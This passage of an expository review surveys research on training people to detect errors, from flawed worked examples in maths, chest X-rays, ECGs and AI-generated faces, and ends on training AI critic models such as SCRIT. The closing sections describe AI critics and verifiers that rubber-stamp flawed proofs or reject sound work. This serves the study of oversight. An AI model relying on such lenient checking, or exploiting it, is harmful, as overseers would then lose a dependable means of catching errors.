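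All the students watched a 12-minute video with two correct worked examples. They then practised on four problems in one of four ways. One group received a correct and an incorrect solution, and had to say which was wrong and at which step. A second group explained why a correct solution was right, a third found and corrected the wrong step in an incorrect solution, and a fourth solved the problems themselves. The table gives average scores on the kinds of problem they had practised.

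| Practice | Time spent | Before | Just after | After 3 weeks | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect solutions together | 8.5 minutes | 26% | 48% | 53% | 60% |
| Correct solutions only | 14.0 minutes | 26% | 51% | 56% | 68% |
| Incorrect solutions only | 14.4 minutes | 28% | 47% | 52% | 59% |
| Solving the problems | 8.3 minutes | 29% | 57% | 62% | 65% |

Everyone improved, and how they had practised made no statistically significant difference at any point. It also made no significant difference on two kinds of problem that the lessons had not covered, where every group scored between 16% and 27%. The later figures come from fewer students (155 after three weeks and 82 after nine months). All of those tested at nine months had taken three more lessons on critical thinking in between, so their progress by then is weak evidence of what four practice problems can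 do.

These results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Just after practice, the students given pairs scored three points lower than those given only correct solutions, a difference of about −0.12 standard deviations. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the 95% interval between −0.55 and 0.31. Real differences were also harder to detect because the tests were unreliable. A student who answered one question correctly was not much more likely to answer the others correctly.

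The students with pairs finished much faster than those who explained single solutions. Van Peppen and colleagues suspect that some just scanned the two texts for the place where they differed, without thinking about the principle. A student can find the wrong step this way without understanding it. Consistent with this, students with pairs who reported more mental effort tended to improve less, which suggests that much of the effort went into handling the materials.

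Van Peppen and colleagues also consider that the practice may have been too short, or that students may have needed to understand the subject better first. They note that in earlier experiments with better results, researchers had told students which solution was wrong and prompted them to reflect on it, whereas students in their own study had to work out which one was wrong.

### Learning what fails

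Most of these tests measured whether students could solve problems. Heemsoth and Heinze (2014), in *The impact of incorrect examples on learning fractions*, also measured negative knowledge. They taught fractions to 195 sixth-grade students and had them reflect on either incorrect or correct examples. Their negative knowledge test, as Barbieri, Booth and colleagues describe it, was multiple-choice, and students had to identify the wrong step in a sample solution. Overseers do a similar task when they locate an error.

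Students who reflected on incorrect examples gained more negative knowledge, but only the more advanced students learned more about fractions from them. Students who knew little at the start learned more about fractions from correct examples. Incorrect examples could therefore make students better at finding a wrong step without making them better at fractions.

Heemsoth and Heinze found that negative knowledge was connected with how much students learned about fractions, but the extra negative knowledge from incorrect examples did not account for the examples' effect on that learning. This is disappointing for a mathematics teacher but more encouraging for someone who trains overseers, because finding the wrong step is the skill they want. It also means a null result on a test of problem solving does not rule out progress in error detection. The 342 students who compared decimals might have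 become better at spotting whole-number thinking in other people's work, but nobody tested this by giving them such work to check.

Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether beginners should see mistakes. Barbieri, Booth and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Große and Renkl, in which students with little prior knowledge benefited less than others from having to find the errors in a solution. They also cite more recent algebra studies in which weaker students benefited especially from incorrect examples. In those studies the materials highlighted the error, so students only had to explain it. This difference may explain much of the conflict, since a beginner who cannot find the mistake cannot reflect on it. Highlighting the error helps beginners understand it, but overseers most need to practise looking for errors, and highlighting removes the need to look.

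Barbieri, Booth and colleagues studied a related skill, error anticipation, which is the ability to predict the mistakes people are likely to make on a problem. They studied 75 eighth-grade algebra students in four classes during a unit that lasted about two months. Two teachers each taught one class with an ordinary textbook and one with a version in which worked examples replaced about half of the practice problems. Some examples were correct, some were incorrect and marked as such, and some left the last steps for the student. Many of the examples included self-explanation prompts, which ask students to explain a step in their own words.

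Before and after the unit, students named two mistakes that a seventh-grader might make in solving 5x − 2 = 8. The researchers separated specific predictions, such as subtracting 2 from both sides instead of adding it, from vague ones, such as putting in random numbers. The average number of specific mistakes rose from 0.78 to 1.57 in the classes with examples and from 1.11 to 1.45 in the other classes, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The number of different types of mistake rose from 0.70 to 1.46 with examples and from 1.03 to 1.32 without, and this difference was significant (p = 0.032, g = 0.59).

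The second result is weaker than it looks. After the unit, the groups differed by an average of only 0.14 types of mistake. Much of the larger gain came from a lower starting point, and groups that start low on a single question often catch up without help. The researchers also assigned whole classes, and with only four, it is hard to separate the textbook's effect from other differences between the classes. Students saw the correct and incorrect examples one after another, mixed with unfinished ones, so the experiment cannot show what the incorrect examples contributed.

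Even so, error anticipation seems worth measuring. Students who predicted more specific mistakes also tended to be better at solving equations (a correlation of 0.42 after the unit), while vague predictions had no such connection. But the mistakes students named most often involved like terms, variables and negative signs, and only negative-sign errors had been among the most common in earlier research on algebra classes. An overseer with similar expectations might concentrate on less common errors.

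### Two syntheses and a disagreement about explanation

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. Erroneous examples had a small but statistically significant average benefit (g = 0.136), which means that the average student given them did better than about 55% of the comparison group. A simple two-group experiment would need about 850 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. None of the experiments above was close to that size, so it is not surprising that their results conflict.

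The other synthesis, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023), covers worked examples of all kinds. It combined 181 effects from 55 studies and found an average benefit of g = 0.48. This is much larger than 0.136, but research on worked examples usually compares them with solving problems unaided, while some of the studies in the analysis by Alemdag and colleagues compared erroneous examples with correct ones, which already teach well.

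Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones. This is weak evidence against pairs, because it compares different studies with different students and tests. Experiments that compared the alternatives directly do not show that mixing is worse. Barbieri, Booth and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment with a computerised algebra tutor, which found no difference between correct examples, incorrect examples and a mixture. *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (Barbieri and Devlin, 2024) found that a mixture did better than either kind alone in a fractions tutor, although solving problems with corrective feedback worked equally well. The synthesis also has little bearing on side-by-side pairs, since it omits Durkin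 and Rittle-Johnson's decimal experiment and Heemsoth and Heinze's study. These were probably left out because they compared one kind of example with another instead of with ordinary practice.

The two syntheses seem to contradict each other on whether explanation helps. Alemdag and colleagues found that students learned more from erroneous examples when they had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues found that worked examples had smaller effects when they came with self-explanation prompts, and they advise that the prompts may not be worth adding.

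Differences between the examples explain much of the contradiction. A good correct example already shows what to do at each step, so a student who has to explain it in writing may spend time and attention on something they already understood. An erroneous example is incomplete without an explanation. In the decimal problem, a student who reads only that 0.25 is wrong may change the answer but keep the whole-number method. Alemdag and colleagues also counted explanations given to students, which require no writing from them and are more likely to be right than those a confused student would write.

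The smaller effects of prompts and of incorrect examples may also be partly the same result. Researchers who use incorrect examples often ask students to explain them, as in the algebra textbook study, which Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues included in their analysis. If the two features often occur together, it is hard to tell from a comparison across studies which one goes with the lower scores. Of the two analyses, the one by Alemdag and colleagues is more relevant to incorrect examples.

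What students write gives some support to this reading. In *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, Barbieri and Silla (2023) reanalysed an experiment with 206 students in eleven algebra classes. Within each class, the original researchers had randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of practice: explaining correct solutions, explaining the errors in incorrect ones, studying correct solutions and answering questions about a mistake someone might make, or just solving the problems.

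All three groups that studied examples learned more about algebraic concepts than the group that only solved problems. Only the students who explained incorrect examples became better at solving equations than that group. Their written explanations referred more often to the principles behind the procedures, which statistically accounted for the advantage of incorrect examples over the other two kinds. But students who understand more may write better explanations, so the writing may reflect learning as well as cause it.

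All three example groups, however, made fewer of the targeted errors during practice, and this accounted for their better understanding of concepts. Correct examples therefore helped students overcome misconceptions too, which weakens the argument that students need to see a misconception applied. On this evidence, the benefit specific to wrong solutions is that they make students think harder about why each step is allowed, as an overseer must when reading an argument line by line.

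*Conditions for effective learning from erroneous examples* (Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer, 2025) reviews 40 studies of erroneous examples and of correct-incorrect pairs in mathematics, medicine and science. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for university teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, the review found that both can improve learning, but the benefit depends strongly on the prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task and what learners already know. This agrees with Alemdag and colleagues about explanation and with Heemsoth and Heinze about prior knowledge.

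### Which studies tested error detection

In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014), 208 middle-school students either identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors with decimals or solved equivalent problems with feedback. The students who worked with erroneous examples did better on a delayed test and were better at judging whether their own answers were correct. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* explains that they judged more accurately how well they were doing on the tests, and adds that they liked the lessons less. Knowing when one's own answer is doubtful is useful to an overseer, but it is not the same as noticing that someone else's is wrong.

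Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, measured how accurately 128 students found and corrected errors in computer code. They treated this accuracy as a possible reason why erroneous examples would help students learn to program. Some errors were in the syntax, the formal structure of the code, and others were in its meaning. Beginners found the errors of meaning too hard to detect. Code with such errors may run without an error message and still do the wrong thing, so human reviewers are also most needed for these errors.

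The table shows which studies tested detection or anticipation.

| Study | Test of detecting or anticipating errors | Result on that test |
|---|---|---|
| Heemsoth and Heinze | Find the wrong step in a solution | Better after incorrect examples than after correct ones |
| Barbieri, Booth and colleagues | Predict two mistakes on one equation | Larger gain in types of mistake, but not clearly in their number |
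| Adams and colleagues | Judge one's own answers | Better after erroneous examples than after problem solving |
| Beege and colleagues | Find and correct errors in code | Errors of meaning too hard for beginners |
| Van Peppen and colleagues | During practice only: say which solution and which step is wrong | No comparison between groups |
| Durkin, 74 students | None, only knowledge of decimals | – |
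| Durkin's dissertation, 342 students | None, only knowledge of decimals | – |
| Barbieri and Silla | None, only knowledge of algebra | – |
| Barbieri and Devlin | None, only knowledge of fractions | – |

Van Peppen and colleagues came close to testing detection, though they didn't set out to. Students given pairs averaged 5.05 out of 8 points for identifying the wrong solution and the wrong step, so they missed a good deal even with the correct solution in front of them. Those who scored higher also tended to improve more at reasoning (a correlation of 0.41). But no one had to check a worked solution in the later tests, so we can't tell whether this practice made anyone a better checker.

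The best evidence that studying mistakes improves detection therefore comes from Heemsoth and Heinze. Their experiment compared incorrect examples with correct ones, and no group studied the two together. Barbieri, Booth and colleagues expected a combination to build more negative knowledge than practice without examples, because what fails is easier to understand next to what works, but their experiment only weakly supports this.

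The test in the fractions study also leaves out part of the overseer's job, which is deciding whether a solution contains an error. Students who are asked which step is wrong already know that one is, so their scores can't be used to calculate d′ or c. Error anticipation is even further from the overseer's job, because students see no solution.

Errors written for a lesson may also be easier to find than real ones. Barbieri, Booth and colleagues describe a 2006 study of high-school physics by Yerushalmi and Polingher. One group looked for mistakes in statements by fictional students, and another in real answers from earlier exams. Most students found the mistakes in the fictional statements, but very few found those in the real answers. The researchers recommend invented mistakes for teaching because a teacher can choose ones that show an important misunderstanding. But if overseers are tested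 on invented mistakes, their course could look far more successful than it is.

Good checkers may also work differently from weak ones. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students thought aloud while they looked for flawed logic in written solutions. Most of the stronger students tried to solve the problem themselves before they read the solution, while most of the average students went straight to the solution and were easily led by it. The stronger students were also more used to solving a problem in several ways and to questioning solutions they were given. The researchers suggest that teachers have students compare several solutions, including flawed ones, but they did not test this. Their observation also suggests a limit to training with pairs, because a learner who is always given a reference solution may never form the habit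 of working out an answer alone, as a strong checker would.

No experiment in the table trained one group on correct-incorrect pairs and another group in a different way, then had both check a mixture of sound and flawed solutions without a reference. Such an experiment would show whether pairs raise d′. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that studying and explaining mistakes can help students find the wrong step in similar work when they know there is one.

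## Learning to see faults in scans, recordings and faces

Tests in medicine and face perception resemble an overseer's job more closely than most classroom tests do. A doctor reading a chest X-ray doesn't know whether the patient is ill, and someone looking at a profile photograph doesn't know whether an AI system made it. In these tests, researchers often mix faulty items with fault-free ones, so they can count false alarms as well as hits. But many of the medical studies ask learners to name a disease, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

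### Diseased scans beside normal ones

Even a healthy chest X-ray is full of shadows from ribs, blood vessels and the heart, and a beginner can mistake them for disease. Comparing a diseased image with a normal one shows which shadows belong there. *Learning radiological appearances of diseases* (2013) describes a test of this idea with 61 medical students, who studied 12 diseases. The researchers randomly assigned 31 students to compare diseased images with normal ones and 30 to study only diseased images. On a later test, the students who had seen normal images were better at diagnosing focal diseases, such as tumours, which affect a single spot. For diffuse diseases, which spread through the lungs, the groups did not differ significantly.

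A likely reason is that the two images mostly match when the disease is focal, so the lesion stands out. When the disease is diffuse, almost everything differs and the student has no obvious place to start.

Kok, de Bruin and colleagues reported a larger experiment in *Case Comparisons* (2015). They randomly assigned 84 medical students to see one of four kinds of image pair: a diseased image beside a normal one, two images of the same disease, two images of different diseases, or two copies of one image, which gave them nothing to compare. The students then took a multiple-choice test with 23 diseased images and six normal ones. The table gives their average results.

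| Pairs studied | Study time | Diseases named correctly | Normal images recognised as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased and normal | 9.0 minutes | 49% | 46% |
| Same disease twice | 7.8 minutes | 54% | 22% |
| Two different diseases | 8.5 minutes | 59% | 35% |
| Two copies of one image | 11.5 minutes | 59% | 33% |

Students who had studied pairs with the same disease recognised only 22% of the normal images, a very high false-alarm rate. Those who had studied normal images recognised 46%, but they also named the fewest diseases, so they may simply have become more willing to call an image normal. We can't tell from the scores, because a student who noticed a problem but named the wrong disease got no credit, and so d′ can't be calculated. Each student also saw only six normal images. With about 18 students in each group, the gap between 46% and 22% is probably real, but the gap between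 46% and 33% could easily be chance.

Kok and colleagues emphasise efficiency, the test score relative to study time. By that measure, the students who compared two diseased images did best, whether the diseases were the same or different. But the students who saw two copies of one image named as many diseases as the other groups and only took a few minutes longer, so comparison saved time without improving diagnosis.

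Eye-tracking data may explain why the pairs did not help students more. Students looked back and forth between the images in 91% of trials, but in a sample of 120 trials, only 12% of these eye movements involved an abnormality. The rest were between areas of healthy anatomy. The share involving an abnormality was 10% when a focal disease appeared beside a normal image and 31% when both images showed the same focal disease. One student ignored the normal image. Teachers therefore can't assume that students will compare the relevant parts of two cases shown side by side.

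A later randomised study of veterinary students gave more support for using normal images. In *Providing comparison normal examples alongside pathologic thoracic radiographic cases*, Sukut, D'Eon and colleagues conclude that these images can help students identify abnormal findings or diagnose disease. Together, the three experiments suggest that a sound example sometimes helps, most plausibly when the fault is confined to one place.

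All three concern what students learn from pairs, which is different from having a normal image available during the diagnosis. Kok and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which radiologists, especially junior ones, found abnormalities more easily with an earlier, normal image alongside. Someone checking an AI system's new proof usually has no such reference, so training has to prepare them to find faults without one.

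The poor scores on normal images should worry anyone who designs a course around errors. Van Geel, Kok and colleagues point out in *Chest X-ray evaluation training* that training in medical images generally concentrates on abnormalities, although normal images are more common in practice. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation*, a review of 81 papers, Kok, van Geel and colleagues (2017) report that educators have difficulty finding scientific evidence on how to design their teaching.

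### Mixing or grouping the practice cases

A teacher also has to decide the order of the examples. In blocked practice, students see several cases of one disease, then several of the next, so they notice what cases of the same disease have in common. Interleaved practice alternates the diseases, which helps students notice the differences between them. Blocked practice also makes the answers predictable, because after three recordings of the same heart condition, a student can guess the fourth without looking at it.

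The best-known medical evidence for interleaving concerns the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, gave 66 first-year medical students the same two-hour lesson and the same 12 practice ECGs. Half practised on each condition straight after learning about it (blocked practice). The other half learned about all the conditions first, then practised on the 12 ECGs in mixed order (interleaved practice). On a test of six new ECGs immediately afterwards, the interleaved group scored 47% and the blocked group 30%, a difference of about one standard deviation.

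This is a large effect for such a small change, but the order of the cases may not explain all of it. The instructor also encouraged the mixed-practice students to compare and contrast the conditions. Each group attended a different session, and the researchers did not randomly assign individual students. The test measured whether students could name the condition, with half marks for a partly correct answer.

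An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that encouraging students to contrast conditions does little on its own. Hatala and colleagues taught 71 students the same conditions in one of two ways. One version went through the features of the tracing, such as the height of a spike, and prompted students to contrast the conditions that affect each feature. The other went through the conditions one by one. The students who had contrasted conditions scored 68% on nine new ECGs and the others scored 63%. The difference was not significant, even though the first group had seen six ECGs a second time.

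Hatala and colleagues offer two explanations. Students may need to know what a condition typically looks like before they can understand which features set it apart. The practice cases were also similar in both versions and mostly grouped by condition. After the section on spike height, for example, students saw five cases of an enlarged heart chamber and one normal ECG. A prompt to contrast conditions helps little when nearly all the cases show the same one.

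Radiology provides some support for mixing. Rozenshtein, Pearson and colleagues (2014) found in *The Effects of Spacing in Radiology Instruction* that students scored 57% after a short session with interleaved cases and 43% after one with grouped cases. The advantage was significant on recall questions (61% against 47%), but not on questions testing induction, the ability to generalise from the examples (53% against 40%, p = 0.1). The two gaps are nearly the same size, so the induction result is better described as inconclusive than negative.

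A second ECG experiment gave the opposite result. Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, taught 80 first-year students at the same medical school to recognise 18 conditions and the normal ECG. Tests at the end of each of three modules showed almost no difference between blocked and interleaved practice. Among the 51 students who returned two to four weeks after the course for a test on 20 new ECGs, those who had practised in blocks scored 34% and those who had practised in mixed order scored 24%.

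A disadvantage that appears only after a delay is surprising, because researchers often report that interleaving makes practice harder but improves later performance. The final test may be unreliable, since more than a third of the students did not take it and some had switched groups to suit their timetables. But Monteiro and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that interleaving may help only once students know the material well enough. Their students had to learn far more conditions than those in the 2003 experiment, with just two or three practice cases of each. Someone who can't yet recognise either of two conditions gains little from seeing them next to each other. The algebra students who compared two unfamiliar methods had the same difficulty.

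On this evidence, blocking is better when learners are still finding out what each kind of case looks like, and mixing is better when they know the kinds but confuse them. People seem to follow a similar order when they teach each other. Hatala and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had to teach someone a new category began with a few typical members, then contrasted these with non-members, and finished with borderline cases. Neither ECG experiment tested such a sequence.

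Monteiro and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from spreading the lessons out. Students who took the three modules over three weeks scored 52% on the end-of-module tests, while those who took all three in one day scored 42%. Weeks later, the two groups scored 34% and 24%.

### Spotting AI-generated faces

Research on faces most clearly separates skill at spotting fakes from a general tendency to call faces fake. People judge portraits from some AI models to be real more often than actual photographs, an effect called AI hyperrealism. An untrained viewer can therefore have a negative d′, which means they label real faces as fake more often than AI-generated ones.

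The usual explanation is that AI-generated faces are close to the average face, and people take an average-looking face for a real one. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), viewers instinctively treat well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces as human, although both qualities are signs of AI. The university's plan for the same project describes earlier research in which people listed the features they had used to judge faces. A computer model that used those features classified 94% of the images correctly, but the people themselves did badly because they drew the wrong conclusions from the same features.

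Many training programmes have instead taught people to look for artefacts, the visible mistakes that a model leaves in an image. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed participants six fake faces with artefacts such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth and an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten faces, with feedback after each one, and saw the artefacts again. The training took about five minutes. The researchers tested ordinary people recruited online and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces. They compared participants who received the training with others who did not.

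In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) had 184 participants judge 16 faces, half of them fake. Then 95 participants learned to inspect a face region by region and look for artefacts, while the other 89 had a coffee break. Everyone then judged 16 more faces. In the table, a hit means calling a fake face fake, and a false alarm means calling a real face fake. The false-alarm rates in the first two rows come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. The values of d′ and c in the last two rows are calculated from the group averages.

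| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues: ordinary people, untrained and trained | 31% → 51% | 46% → 49% | −0.49 → −0.07 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Gray and colleagues: super-recognisers, untrained and trained | 41% → 64% | 39% → 37% | 0.02 → 0.74 | 0.32 → −0.02 |
| Rehman and colleagues: before and after training | 57% → 79% | 22% → 37% | 0.94 → 1.15 | 0.30 → −0.24 |
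| Rehman and colleagues: before and after a break | 58% → 58% | 21% → 22% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.29 |

All three trained groups caught at least 20 percentage points more fakes, but the gains mean different things. The super-recognisers became more skilful, since they caught more fakes without rejecting more real faces. The ordinary people in Gray and colleagues' experiment improved from below chance to chance level. The participants trained by Rehman and colleagues mostly became more suspicious. Their overall accuracy rose by less than four points, from about 67% to 71%, and was not significantly higher than that of the people who had taken a break. If only 5% of the faces had been fake, about 12% of the faces they called fake would have been fake before training, and about 10% after it.

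Gray and colleagues also tested whether a side-by-side comparison helps people while they are judging. New participants saw a real and a fake face together and had to pick the fake. Ordinary people chose correctly 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers scored 54% and 64%. Guessing would give 50%. The two faces in a pair showed different people, matched only for apparent gender and ethnicity, so most differences between them had nothing to do with AI. Such a pair helps the viewer much less than two versions of a solution that differ at a single step.

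Two newer programmes have had better results by teaching people about the face as a whole. Southampton's programme, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes and explains which features are misleading, which are useful but often overlooked, and which to ignore. According to the project plan, learners practise by guessing whether faces are real or AI-generated, with feedback after each guess. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 participants. People did worse than chance before the programme or after an unrelated task, and better than chance after the programme. In the two experiments that tested a shortened version, they were still above chance 20 days later. The university reports that hits rose and false alarms fell, so participants did not merely become more sceptical of every face.

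The other programme leaves learners to work out the rules themselves. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues had 45 people rate faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Dawel, Mah and colleagues explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that participants rated about 100 faces and knew which ones were AI-generated, but nobody told them how the qualities differed between real and AI-generated faces. They then had to find the AI-generated face among three new ones. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, against 33% for guessing, and every participant improved. A laboratory in Canada obtained equally strong results. People who took the test twice without training did not show the same gains, so practice at the test does not explain the improvement.

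Being more suspicious of faces in general can't raise the score on this test, because one of the three faces is always fake. For the same reason, the score doesn't measure how often a trained person would reject a real face seen alone. Judging one face alone is closer to an overseer's situation.

One difference between these programmes and the less successful ones is that their learners studied more unflawed items. Rehman and colleagues illustrated their lessons on artefacts with flawed fake images. A learner who has seen only those knows that fake faces can look odd, but not how many real faces do too. Similarly, the radiology students who got the fewest normal images right had studied only pairs of images showing the same disease. Participants in the two newer programmes saw many real faces and knew, or soon found out, that they were real. For faces, this explanation of the newer programmes'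 success is plausible but untested, because none of the face experiments varied only the share of real faces.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from feedback. Gray and colleagues describe two earlier studies of artefact training. In one, Nightingale and Farid combined advice about artefacts with feedback on every face, and accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. In the other, Bray and colleagues gave people labelled examples or advice, with no mention of feedback. Their trained groups scored about 60% and an untrained group 51%, which was not a significant difference. The gains are almost the same size, so comparing the two studies provides little evidence about the effect of feedback. DISCERN-AI combines feedback with explanations, and its experiments don't separate their effects. The case for feedback rests mainly on the reasoning that people who misread a cue won't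 find out without it.

Training can also improve face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Rehman and colleagues report that, in a 2021 study, Towler and colleagues taught people to compare faces one region at a time and to rely most on the regions that best reveal identity, such as the ears. Accuracy rose by 6%. Rehman and colleagues used this method in their course, including its ranking of the regions. But a region that helps people tell two faces apart may not help them tell a photograph from a fake, which might be one reason the course added so little skill.

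### From visible faults to reasoned ones

Learners in all these studies could see the fault, or at least the evidence for it, in the image. A shadow on a lung is visible even to a student who doesn't know what it means. But a flipped sign in a proof looks exactly like a correct one, so the reader has to work out what the sign should be, and practice at looking can't replace that. The same is true of a program that runs without an error message but returns the wrong number. Overseers can recognise some faults on sight, such as a password written into a program's code, and this kind of training seems best suited to those.

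People can also misread the general appearance of AI work, as they do with faces. A reviewer may take fluent prose or tidy code as a sign of care, but an AI system produces both even when the content is wrong. If so, part of a course could teach reviewers which impressions to distrust, as DISCERN-AI does. None of these studies tested this with written work.

Even within images, it is unclear how far the skill extends. Dawel and colleagues trained and tested people on faces from one model, StyleGAN3, and don't yet know whether the training works on faces from other models. Artefacts are especially short-lived clues, and Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that they can disappear with a software update or a different prompt. Rehman and colleagues used fakes from two kinds of generator. Training raised detection of one kind from 25% to 63%, but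 people already caught 89% of the other, which left little room to improve. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* argues against a single skill that covers both. If skill at spotting fake faces doesn't carry over to fake voices, it is unlikely to carry over to checking proofs.

The training methods may carry over to proofs and programs better than the skill itself. Teachers could still mix sound and flawed work, alternate types of error once learners know them, and tell learners after each judgement whether they were right. It is a hypothesis that this would raise d′ there. A student can judge a hundred faces in an hour, but a reviewer might need an hour for one proof, so a course on proofs would have to work with far fewer examples.

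## Turning solution pairs into training data for an AI critic

Developers can train an AI critic on hundreds of thousands of solutions, far more than a human reviewer could study. But each solution needs a good critique for the critic to learn from. People write critiques slowly, and a language model that writes them unaided misses many errors. A model that is also given a correct solution can write better critiques, which developers can use to train the critic.

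### How a critic learns, and how it fails

Developers turn a general language model into a critic through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model a problem, a solution and a finished critique, and adjust the model to make it more likely to write that critique. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques, and developers adjust it to make critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely.

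Models without such training often approve flawed steps. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this rubber-stamping. The critic goes through a solution line by line and calls each line correct, including the one with the error. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained only to reach the right final answer often declare proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes the same tendency in AI checkers of web tasks, which are especially likely to approve near misses. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest option took sensible steps and found a product that was close to what the user wanted but not the cheapest.

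According to *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), wrongful approval occurs when models check their own work, that of closely related models, or that of stronger models. An overseer of advanced AI may well have to rely on critics in one of these positions.

We can estimate the size of the bias from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which a critic responds to another model's answer. In all five pairings of models, critics wrongly endorsed answers more often than they wrongly objected. In a pairing of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, the critic objected to 49% of wrong answers to abstract pattern puzzles and to 3% of right ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 1.0, so the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was very reluctant to object.

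Critics can also be too harsh. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on code that describes digital circuits. The models reviewed correct and buggy versions of 114 designs, seeing one version at a time. Overall, they missed 4% of the bugs and rejected 24% of the correct versions. If we treat the 12 models as one checker, d′ is about 2.4 and c is about −0.5. Language models therefore don't always rubber-stamp work, and training that only makes critics harsher would make some of them worse.

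### From two solutions to one training example

Tang and colleagues call their method SCRIT, for "self-evolving critic". They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques with the help of correct solutions, then trained the same model to write them without the solutions.

They began with 452,000 mathematics problems and had seven models solve each one. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, and kept only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. After they limited how many came from each model, about 665,000 solutions remained, half of them correct.

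Suppose a problem asks what an £80 jacket costs after a shop cuts its price by 25% and then raises the reduced price by 25%.

| | Reference solution | Solution to critique |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80 × 0.75 = 60 | 25% of 80 is 20, so the reduced price is 60 |
| Step 2 | 60 × 1.25 = 75 | Raising it by 25% adds the 20 back, which makes 80 |
| Step 3 | The jacket costs £75 | The jacket costs £80 |

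Tang and colleagues gave each incorrect solution a randomly chosen correct one as its reference. They also gave each correct solution a different correct one as its reference, so the model had to approve sound work that might use another method. In school algebra, comparing two correct methods made students more willing to accept unconventional ones, and these pairs may make a critic more willing to accept them too.

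The model then writes its critique in four stages. It first analyses the reference, listing the main concepts, the crucial steps and likely pitfalls. It might note that each percentage applies to the price at that moment, and that people often assume a 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out. Next it goes through the other solution step by step and stops at the first error. Step 1 is right, but step 2 is wrong, because 25% of 60 is 15. Third, it concludes that the solution is incorrect and first goes wrong at step 2. Finally, it corrects the solution by keeping step 1 and continuing with 60 + 15 = 75.

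Tang and colleagues write the finished critique as a tuple, or ordered list:

c = (e, l, t), with l = (y, j)

Here e is the series of comments on the steps, l is the conclusion and t is the correction. In the conclusion, y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and j is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For the jacket example, l = (0, 2).

The verdict comes after the comments on the steps, and Mahmud's experiments suggest that this order matters. Putting the reason before the verdict, with no other change, raised three models' accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling the models to trace the logic carefully did not help when they still had to give the verdict first. Once a model had given a verdict, its later reasoning rarely changed it.

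Even with a reference, the model writes some bad critiques. It may approve steps 1 and 2, notice that the answer differs from the reference, and announce that step 3 is wrong. Its correction would then say that the price rises to £80 and that the jacket costs £75, which makes no sense. To remove such critiques, Tang and colleagues had the model check each correction as if it were a new solution:

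v(c) = 1 if g(p, t) = (1, −1), and 0 otherwise

In this formula, p is the problem and g is the conclusion the model reaches about the correction without a reference. They kept a critique only if v(c) = 1, meaning the model judged its correction to be right and free of errors.

This filter has two weaknesses. The checker is the same model working without a reference, so it may accept a bad correction. The formula as written also tests only the correction, so a critique that wrongly blamed step 1 but then reached £75 by sound steps would pass.

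About 342,000 critiques, or 51%, passed. The pass rate was 92% for one set of primary-school problems and 27% for olympiad problems, so the surviving critiques over-represent easier problems. From these, Tang and colleagues took 170,000 training examples, half about correct solutions. They then removed the references, because a critic in use will not have one. During fine-tuning, the model was given the jacket problem and the flawed solution, and learned to produce the comments, the conclusion and the correction.

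Tang and colleagues describe this as improvement without external supervision. That is true of the critiques but less so of the answer key, because a separate model specialised in mathematics produced the answers and a second model selected the more reliable ones. When people checked 100 of the selected answers, about 85% were right. Some of the "correct" references must therefore be wrong, and others may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

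### Which critiques make the best lessons

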